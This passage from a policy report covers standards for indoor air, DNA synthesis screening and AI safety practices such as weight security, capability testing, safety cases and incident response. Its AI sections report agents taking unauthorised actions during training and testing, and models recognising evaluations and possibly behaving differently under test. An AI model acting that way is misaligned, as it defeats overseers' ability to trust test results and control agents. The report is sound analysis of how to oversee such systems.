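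Cleaner air could give people more time to respond to an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, half of them in buildings that a standard could cover. If cleaner air prevents 70 per cent of the infections in those buildings, each person infects 1.95 others on average. The epidemic still grows, but starting from one case, the tenth round of infection has about 800 new cases instead of 59,000. People would still infect each other at home, since few families would pay for this much airflow, and in conversations at close range.

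Air standards also reduce colds and flu in ordinary years. Zaatari cites an estimate that every dollar spent on indoor air returns between $18 and $47. She works for companies in the indoor-air business, and the true figure must vary widely between buildings. But even a much smaller return would give employers and schools a reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that may never come.

Standard 241 is less useful against an unknown pathogen because someone has to notice the danger before the authorities can order the special mode's extra clean air. A pathogen that spreads for a long time without causing symptoms could infect people around the world before then. Running the equipment every day would remove this delay, but owners would have to pay for the extra energy and filters all year.

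## How is the screening of DNA orders standardised, and who can enforce it?

Laboratory rules govern people who already have a pathogen. Somebody without one could try to build it from synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus this way, without using any natural virus. Some experts think the practical skill required is a bigger obstacle than getting the DNA, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. But the order is a convenient point for a check, because a company has to know the sequence before it can make the DNA.

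Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before manufacture. A genetic sequence is a string of chemical units called nucleotides, so software can compare an order with databases of known sequences. If part of the order matches a sequence of concern, one that may contribute to harm, the software flags it. An employee then checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and what the DNA is for. The company can make the order, refuse it or, if it has serious concerns, report it to the authorities.

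Most flagged orders are probably innocent. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need a gene from the virus its vaccine targets. Sequence screening cannot distinguish this laboratory from a dangerous buyer who orders the same gene, so checking the customer matters as much as checking the sequence. The customer check is also harder to standardise, because somebody has to judge whether a stranger's research is genuine.

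### From an industry protocol to an ISO standard

Some companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to, but others screened only sometimes or not at all. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a harmless fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer seven manufacturers formed a group to agree on common practices. The group worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

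Manufacturers then disagreed about how much effort screening should take. An association of German companies drafted a code under which human experts would examine the closest match to each suspicious order. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a prepared list instead. The automatic check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many companies already did more, and the two manufacturers dropped the idea within months. Competition did not lower the standard in this case, though the companies involved had already chosen to screen.

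In November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announced a shared protocol. Members compare every order with data on regulated pathogens and with large public databases. A human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. Members keep their records for eight years. Since 2017 they have promised to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA manufacturer, calls the system useful but "largely an honor system".

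The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. The department asked companies to look for any stretch of 200 nucleotides whose closest known match came from a pathogen or toxin on a government control list. Some people in the industry thought this standard was lower than the one they already followed.

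In 2023 the department issued much broader guidance, which asked providers to check stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, to screen RNA as well as DNA, and to look for harmful sequences from any organism, whether or not the government regulated it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, explains that the guidance also covers manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The guidance asks scientists who pass a sequence of concern to a colleague to check the recipient and keep a record.

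There was no penalty for ignoring either document. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of research grants. From 26 April 2025, federally funded life scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that declared they followed the framework. Providers could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the government had not decided how to check their declarations. This was what the first section called a supplier's declaration of conformity, without certification.

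Nine days after that date, the executive order on dangerous research told officials to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* promised an update once the new version was ready. The revision took eighteen months, and in the meantime experts disagreed about whether the old framework still applied. Epstein and colleagues describe it as rescinded and report confusion among academic scientists, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as remaining in place until the revision. On 2 October 2026, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* warned companies that stricter requirements would begin on 13 October, although the government had not issued the guidance they needed to meet them.

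ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, is a standard that providers in any country can follow. It mainly covers the quality of manufactured genes and genomes, but it also requires providers to screen for harmful sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, identify their customers, and check that each order fits what they know about the customer. A third part, ISO 20688-3, would cover standardised sequence screening, but it was still "tentative" in October 2026, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.

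Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, want American purchasing rules to build on the ISO standard, so that a provider could use one certificate in many countries. A government could also defend its rules more easily in a trade dispute if they were based on an ISO standard, for the reasons given in the second section.

### What counts as a sequence of concern

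The 2010 guidance told companies to look for sequences from pathogens on government lists, which had the advantage of already existing in law. But much of a dangerous bacterium's DNA has ordinary functions, such as digesting sugar, and is no more dangerous than the DNA of a harmless relative. A company that flags all of it will spend a lot of time investigating innocent customers. A list of pathogens also leaves out harmful genes in unlisted organisms.

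The alternative is to define a sequence of concern by its function, as one known to contribute to disease or toxicity. US officials have moved back and forth between the two approaches. The 2023 guidance covered all sequences distinctive to a listed pathogen, as well as harmful sequences from other sources. A draft of the 2024 framework covered only sequences unique to listed pathogens. The final version, five months later, covered only those pathogens' genes known to contribute to harm, with a plan to add some from other organisms in 2026.

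A definition based on function works only if someone knows what each gene does. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would help an organism cause disease. Biologists know much more now, but there are still many genes they have not studied closely. A cautious provider would flag an unstudied gene from a dangerous virus, while another might reasonably let it through.

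Many companies asked the government to publish a database of dangerous sequences. The government declined in 2010 because it thought a consistent database was not yet feasible. Others worried that a public database would guide people to the most dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a free screening service that began at MIT, avoids this risk by encrypting both the customer's order and the database before comparing them, so both stay secret.

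Without an agreed definition, a provider that flags too much loses customers to competitors that ask fewer questions, but if it flags too little, a regulator may later decide that it broke the rules. Jacob Beal of Raytheon BBN Technologies and Tessa Alexanian, then at the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, argued in a 2025 paper that this gives even responsible companies a reason to oppose strict enforcement.

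*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* proposes enforcing standards first where experts already agree. A 2026 summary with the same title reports that experts in an IGSC exercise agreed about roughly 76 per cent of the sequences they examined and disputed only 5 per cent. The other 19 per cent or so were too poorly studied to classify. A regulator could hold providers to the agreed answer where there was one and let providers use their own judgement on the rest while research continued.

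Beal and Alexanian propose to tighten the rules in three phases. Providers would first have to prove that their screening systems work at a basic level, then meet fuller standards for checking sequences and customers. Later improvements would include approving trusted customers in advance and a system for reporting anomalies, like the one airlines use for near misses. At each phase, companies that had already adopted the standard would have a commercial reason to want it enforced against the rest.

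They want industry to lead because they think governments lack the staff to assess individual sequences, and that officials worried about security might set rules so strict that research suffers or customers order from abroad. Companies would then decide how much checking they have to do, an arrangement that worked poorly for the chemical industry. The first phase is also weak on its own, since a company can have a screening system and use it badly, and an unfamiliar danger is more likely to be among the 240 sequences than among the 760. Still, if some companies do not screen at all, making them catch the clear cases would probably prevent more harm than years of argument about the rest.

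The plan's progress is unclear. Beal and Alexanian expect the standards to come from an industry group called the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that the group had released its first standards by September 2025, covering viruses that could cause pandemics and regulated toxins. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the group had published a roadmap but no standards or test sets.

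### Testing the providers

In August 2025 NIST began a monthly test with IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Each month's set contains 1,000 sequences. A provider labels each one "flag" or "no flag" and returns its answers for scoring. NIST classes 200 of the sequences as dangerous and 200 as harmless, and does not grade the other 600.

The score has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous sequences the provider flags, and accuracy is the share of all sequences it labels correctly. To pass, a provider needs a sensitivity above 0.95 and an accuracy above 0.75. In July 2026 the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788.

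The accuracy mark is surprisingly low. Suppose a provider flags 191 of the 200 dangerous sequences, a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent, and clears 110 of the 200 harmless ones. If accuracy covers all 400 graded sequences, the provider is right about 301 of them, or 75.25 per cent, and passes despite wrongly flagging 45 per cent of the harmless sequences.

The typical provider does much better. The July medians would fit a company that flagged about 193 of the dangerous sequences and cleared 198 of the 200 harmless ones, though only roughly, because the two medians may come from different companies. That clearance rate is a specificity (the share of harmless sequences correctly let through) of 99 per cent.

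Even a specificity of 99 per cent can produce an enormous number of false alarms, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose that 10 orders in every million are dangerous, which is an invented figure. The other 999,990 are harmless, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them:

| Per million orders | 99% specificity | 55% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged, at 96.75% sensitivity | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
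| Harmless orders flagged | About 10,000 | About 450,000 |
| Staff time, at half an hour per false alarm | 5,000 hours | 225,000 hours |

At 99 per cent specificity, about one flagged order in a thousand is dangerous, and handling the false alarms takes roughly three full-time employees. At 55 per cent, which NIST's pass marks would allow, it takes about 125. No company would pay for that many. Staff would more likely start approving flagged orders without looking closely, and a dangerous order would get through even though the software had caught it. Most real orders probably look nothing like a pathogen, so the actual number of false alarms may be much lower than the test implies. Even so, a separate minimum for specificity would stop the worst systems from passing.

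The monthly test also doesn't cover what happens after screening flags an order. Participation is voluntary, and providers run the test themselves. NIST receives the results without the companies' names, which may encourage them to take part, but scientists therefore cannot use the scores to choose a supplier.

NIST learned more about the whole process by placing real orders. In June 2025 it needed DNA containing pieces of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. The provider it approached flagged the order and asked for more information about the customer. NIST then sent the same order to other companies. Providers followed up in some way on nine of the twelve orders and filled the other three without following up.

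Those three orders are not necessarily failures. NIST says the provider may not have screened, its software may have judged the sequences safe, or it may have recognised NIST as a legitimate buyer. A well-known government laboratory is about as trustworthy as a customer can be, so the exercise cannot show how the same companies would treat a stranger. The sample of twelve orders is also very small. Even if NIST had picked providers at random, three in twelve would be compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 57 per cent.

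### Proteins designed by AI

Most screening software checks whether an order resembles known sequences. This check is less reliable now that scientists can use AI to design proteins that look unfamiliar but may do the same job as natural ones.

In October 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft, DNA manufacturers and IBBIS reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade some screening tools. After an update that the team helped to develop, the software flagged all but 3 per cent of the concerning designs, according to Epstein and colleagues. The team ran its tests entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* adds that screening companies released their fixes before the paper appeared.

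NIST tested AI-redesigned versions of safe proteins in the lab, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and found that a design could have a predicted structure close to the original's without keeping its function. Some of the designs that screening software misses would therefore be harmless, though nobody can say how many without making and testing them.

A standard based on a fixed list of sequences will go out of date as design tools improve. Mehta and Hopkins favour standards based on what a screening tool can detect, so that providers have to keep passing new tests. NIST's monthly schedule suits this approach, since a pass in one year is poor evidence about the next. However, testers still have to know which new designs would be harmful.

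Supporters of screening have become more cautious about it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has promoted screening for years, warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further updates. They expect better software to solve much of the problem, but write that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

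### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order, the White House issued its *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

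This replaces self-declaration with checks by a government agency. NIST will write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers, including with trial orders meant to expose weaknesses. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, a job that Beal and Alexanian thought industry should lead. Companies will at last have an official standard for which sequences to flag, but they will depend on one agency to keep it up to date.

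The government enforces the policy mainly by penalising buyers. A scientist who uses an uncertified supplier can lose funding at once, and may also face a five-year ban and penalties under the False Claims Act, as under the policy on high-risk research. A violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories order.

Suppliers have more to fear from losing customers than from a fine. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of the American customers for synthetic DNA. Losing certification would cost a company that sells to many of these organisations far more than screening does, but it would cost nothing to a company that sells only to private customers.

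The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages suppliers to screen every order, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A later president could also rewrite the policy, as President Trump did with the 2024 framework.

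Specialists gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper article that draws on a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford regarded the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, and NIST may not receive the funding its duties depend on. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would start screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic.

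### Bills and foreign rules

A law could put the duty to screen directly on the seller. Several governments have considered one, but none of the proposals below had become law at the date shown:

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Suppliers to federal life-science grantees | Condition of funding | Issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
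| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All providers selling to US customers | National law | Still a bill on 12 November 2026 |
| California bill AB 1864 | Providers within the state's reach | State law | Introduced in February 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | EU law, enforced by member states | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
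| UK screening guidance | Nobody, though it is meant for all providers and users | None | Published in October 2024 |

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would subject providers to audits and adversarial testing, in which testers act like dangerous customers. The Department of Commerce would draw up the list of sequences of concern. A House bill, H.R. 10197, is similar. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

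Since 2022, California has required its state university system to develop purchasing guidance that favours providers with safeguards. AB 1864, which Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced in February 2026, would require providers to screen orders. Gammack credits California for acting but would prefer a national law, because a provider might otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. A technology trade group raised the same objection to a 2021 Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified providers up to $1,000 a day. The bill's sponsors withdrew it before a vote.

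The EU proposal has the most severe penalties. National authorities would audit providers according to their risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual global revenue. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins expected it to be adopted in 2027.

British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023. Under it, providers should verify every customer's identity and ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition to reinforce it. New Zealand's government proposed making screening mandatory, but the bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

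Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could lead many foreign companies to screen their orders. American customers buy perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to meet American requirements to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that a law covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This assumes that foreign companies that screen their American orders will screen their other orders too. They may well do so to avoid running two systems, but an American law could not easily force them to.

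### Why some providers want regulation

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Gammack complains that a rival that skips screening may win the sale. This disadvantage has grown because synthetic DNA has become cheaper while experts' time has not. A mandatory standard would make every competitor bear the same cost.

Companies also share a reputation, as chemical manufacturers did after Bhopal, so even a careful provider could lose much of its business after an attack with mail-order DNA. Clear rules would also give it a better defence in court if something went wrong.

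In June 2026 the leaders of several American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, security experts and former White House officials among the other supporters.

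Large providers also have a self-interested reason to favour regulation, because fixed screening costs take a larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. If running a screening system cost $500,000 a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 0.5 per cent of revenue for a provider with $100 million in sales and 25 per cent for one with $2 million. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules might entrench the biggest companies for this reason. Free software from SecureDNA and IBBIS reduces the problem, and small providers can pay a specialist to screen for them, but somebody still has to investigate the flagged orders.

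### How much coverage is enough

By 2030, Sentinel Bio aims to have more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate scientists to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

If 80 per cent of companies screened their orders, someone who ordered from one company at random would have a one in five chance of avoiding screening, but someone who ordered from two would have a 96 per cent chance of being screened at least once. A company that refused a suspicious order without reporting it would achieve little if the buyer could try elsewhere, whereas a report might lead the police to the buyer. The new American policy is therefore considerably stronger for making verified screeners report flagged orders to federal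 authorities such as the FBI.

However, a determined buyer would look for a company that does not screen rather than choose one at random. Sentinel Bio wants policies and public disclosures to leave such a person unsure which providers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because honest scientists need to know which suppliers have passed, and a list of those suppliers also suggests which have not. The conflict disappears only if nearly every provider has to screen, which supports a law covering the whole market more than a condition attached to grants.

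## Which AI safety practices can be written as standards?

NIST can score DNA providers because it has an agreed answer for every sequence it grades. AI developers have no such answers for most of their safety practices. An outsider could check some of these practices today, but others are still closer to intentions than to procedures that can be checked.

O’Keefe and colleagues see the restating of loose practices in precise terms as a main benefit of standardization, but they think only some AI safety practices are suitable. Cihon, in his comment on their essay, proposed surveying experts regularly about how mature each practice is. A survey would collect opinions, whereas four tests look at the practice itself:

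1. The object is clear. An inspector knows which models, teams or machines the standard covers.
2. The criterion is measurable. Something observable separates a pass from a fail.
3. Two assessors would agree. Competent people with the same evidence reach the same verdict.
4. Meeting the criterion lowers the harm that the standard is supposed to prevent.

A pressure limit for boilers passes all four. The boiler is a particular steel vessel, a gauge shows its pressure, two inspectors read the same number, and lower pressure makes an explosion less likely. AI safety practices do less well:

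| Practice | Clear object | Measurable | Assessors agree | Lowers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management systems | Yes | Yes, for procedures | Mostly | Unproven |
| Security of model weights, lower levels | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for theft |
| Security of model weights, highest levels | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Capability testing | Yes, with careful drafting | Yes | Mostly | Only if tests predict real behaviour |
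| Capability thresholds | Partly | Seldom | Often not | Only if the threshold is in the right place |
| Safety cases | Yes | No | Often not | Unproven |
| Incident response | Mostly | In parts | In parts | Probably |

Only the lower levels of weight security and some individual steps in incident response pass all four. These are judgements, and better testing methods could change several of them.

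### Management systems

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whether a hospital with one diagnostic program or a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable current models).

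Senior managers must write an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. The organisation then decides which risks it will accept, assesses its AI systems against those criteria, and repeats the assessment at planned intervals and before significant changes. It must consider harm to individuals and society, including harm from foreseeable misuse. It compares its precautions with a list of 38 controls and explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. It must also audit itself and correct any problems the audits find.

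The controls are general. The testing control requires an organisation to define its own tests and criteria for using them. Another requires the organisation to give people a way to report concerns about its AI, and the accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. That could matter a great deal if an engineer thinks her employer is about to release something dangerous.

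Two certifiers would usually agree about whether a company has these procedures, but they would learn less about how safe its models are, because the company sets its own limit on risk. A developer that accepts a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a serious accident and one that accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance could both earn a certificate by following their own criteria. The company also decides what the audit covers, so a certificate might include its customer-service chatbot and leave out the team training its next model. None of the main clauses mentions catastrophic risk, although every organisation must decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI management.

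There appears to be no study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces accidents. Evidence on comparable certificates for workplace safety and in the chemical industry is mixed.

### Securing model weights

Somebody who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels and defined each by the attacker that the defences should probably stop:

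| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, such as a criminal gang |
| 4 | A hundred people with a year and up to $10 million, such as a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| 5 | A thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion, such as the same agency's highest priority |

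A standard for protecting model weights has an unusually clear object, because weights are files and a company can list every copy. An assessor can also count the people who can read them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends limiting the number of people who can reach the weights without anyone else's approval, and that number is easy to audit.

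At the lower levels, an assessor can go further and hire people to attack the company. A frontier developer could afford ten professionals for a few months, though they would be expensive. Nobody can test level 5 this way, because the test would cost up to a billion dollars and the attackers would need methods that only intelligence agencies have. The RAND report therefore lists precautions for each level, and a standard would have to rely on such a list. Assessors could agree that a company had taken every precaution on it and still disagree about whether they would stop a determined government.

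Securing a model's weights reduces the harm from theft. It does not prevent customers from misusing the model through the developer's own website, and it is irrelevant if the developer gives the weights away. If the model is an agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, the security measures must also withstand the model itself. Shah and colleagues recommend treating such a system as an untrusted insider.

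### Writing a clause on capability testing

Most proposals for AI safety standards include something like "developers shall test for dangerous capabilities before release". An inspector could do nothing with that sentence. Here is an attempt to turn it into a requirement for one capability, breaking into computer networks. The numbers are illustrative:

| Part | Draft requirement | Still undecided |
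|---|---|---|
| Scope | Before anyone outside the company can use a new general-purpose model, an independent assessor shall test whether it can break into computer networks. | Does a small update count as a new model? What about use inside the company? |
| Method | The assessor shall set 300 tasks on simulated networks, drawn at random from a secret collection. The model shall have the tools that a customer could give it and no training to refuse. | Who writes the tasks? How much time and computing power does the model get? |
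| Pass criterion | The model shall complete none of the tasks. | What may a developer do with a model that fails? |
| Record | The developer shall keep the model version, settings and transcripts for five years and send the assessor's report to the regulator before release. | Should the public see the results, if they could help criminals choose a model? |

The words "before release" seriously weaken the clause. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected somebody outside the company. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent any of them, so the clause would need an earlier trigger, such as the first time a model runs with access to real tools.

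The same incidents suggest that leading models would fail the draft criterion. The standard would then have to ban them or allow them with safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. If it allowed them, an assessor would need to test the safeguards as well.

The test method also affects the result. Shah and colleagues point out that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. To compensate, they suggest giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also suggest keeping testers separate from the people who built them. A standard could fix the size of these advantages so that different laboratories got similar results, but any figure would be partly arbitrary.

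### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model has the same small probability *p* of completing each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes none of *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to exp(−*np*). So *np* is about ln 20, which is 3.0, and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

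If the model completes none of the 300 tasks in the draft clause, the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below 3/300, or 1 per cent. But a criminal who could make 100 independent attempts at a 1 per cent success rate would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The assessor needs about 30,000 tasks with no successes to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 if the model succeeds once. If each task cost $10, an invented figure, 30,000 tasks would cost $300,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The formula works equally well for safeguards if each trial is a harmful request and the assessor counts the requests that get through.

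The assumptions are a bigger problem than the cost. Running 300 prompts 100 times each produces 30,000 trials, but if the model handles every repetition of a prompt in the same way, they provide little more evidence than 300 trials would. The trials must also resemble real use. If a safeguard passes 30,000 trials in English, but 5 per cent of real requests are in other languages and it fails on 1 in 100 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, five times the bound the assessor calculated. Attackers make this worse by searching for prompts that get past the safeguard. Once one of them finds such a prompt, others can copy it, and the average failure rate is no longer a good measure of the danger.

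The calculation does not hold for real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a model could pass a million trials, but the bound of 3 in a million would apply only to its behaviour under test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models of that time could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real conditions for a test, because it may then do things it would otherwise avoid. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection, according to TechRadar.

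Measurements of general ability have become less stable too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

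If a standard used this number to require extra safeguards above nine hours, a 20 per cent correction could move a model from ten hours to eight and release the developer from the duty, although the model had not changed. A 30-hour threshold would be worse, because nobody could tell which models had crossed it. Testers can write longer tasks, but a task that takes a person a month is expensive to write and to try out on people. Developers may also release a better model before the new tasks are ready.

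### Thresholds and precursor capabilities

Several frontier developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, collects complaints that these thresholds are too vague. OpenAI's 2023 policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. If a model raised a beginner's chance of success from 5 to 8 per cent, assessors could disagree about whether the improvement was meaningful, because it is a 60 per cent increase but only three percentage points.

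The British government has recommended thresholds on which observers with the same information would agree, which is almost the same as the agreement test. Developers can come closer to meeting this test by tying each threshold to a score on a set of tasks, as Shah and colleagues propose. The score can be measured, but someone still has to decide which score corresponds to danger in the real world.

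Pistillo wants standards bodies to replace broad thresholds with a shared list of precursor capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model would probably need to recognise that it was being tested to deceive its testers, and a laboratory can measure that skill with ordinary questions. Developers would promise to apply particular safeguards once a model acquired particular precursors, and laws could cite the list.

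If a skill really is necessary for a dangerous task, a model without it cannot do the task, however hard an attacker tries. A model with the skill might still be harmless, so a list of such skills would cause some false alarms, but it would give developers time to prepare. Narrow skills are also easier to measure than "assistance with weapons", and a common list would let outsiders compare companies.

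But it is difficult to know whether a skill is necessary. A model that is bad at chemistry could pass the chemistry to a specialised program, and a standard that treated chemistry as essential would miss the danger. Pistillo himself raises the objection that experts may never agree on the precursors, or that the list may be out of date by the time they do, since an ISO standard usually takes about three years. He concedes that it might be easier to write better definitions of the existing thresholds.

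He proposes starting with the parts on which experts already agree, much as Beal and Alexanian propose for DNA sequences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could draft a first version, and standards bodies could then bring in other participants. He cites SERT as a precedent, a method for measuring the energy efficiency of computer servers that began in a small consortium and later became part of an international standard. The precedent is somewhat weak because no instrument measures deception in an AI system as directly as a meter measures a server's electricity use.

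The proposal would make thresholds more measurable and help assessors agree. Whether it would reduce harm depends on listing the right precursors and on timing, because a precursor gives early warning only while models still lack it. Some of the agents behind the 2026 incidents had presumably already acquired several.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written them. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for AI. In the first, developers use capability tests to argue that the model cannot cause a given harm. In the second, they accept that the model could cause it and use the results of attempts to break the safeguards to argue that the safeguards will hold.

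Shah and colleagues acknowledge that developers can measure how hard it is to get past their safeguards but need more research to relate this to the overall risk. For example, if skilled testers spent 500 hours trying to get dangerous instructions from a model and failed, one reviewer might conclude that the risk is acceptable because few criminals would spend as long. Another might object that criminals share their discoveries, so a thousand of them could spend far more than 500 hours between them.

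Pistillo calls current AI safety cases "best-guess" arguments, which show a developer's reasoning but guarantee nothing. He still wants developers to write one before continuing to develop a model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and to stop if the argument fails. A standard could require all of this, and could also require the developer to list its assumptions and pay an independent reviewer to challenge them. A review like this might have exposed Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react. But a standard cannot yet specify what makes a safety case's conclusion correct, so two reviewers can agree that a case has every required part and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

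### Incidents in training and evaluation

Developers may be able to agree on how to respond to an incident before they agree on how to prove that one won't happen. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for incidents that happen while developers train or test AI agents. NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, led the work. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because of a recent executive order. The practices build on older guidance about cyberattacks and on CAISSI's experience testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov.

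They depend on a new term, "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, as long as they define the agent's task or protect human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system, and the damage need not involve hacking. For example, an unauthorised payment made by an agent could qualify.

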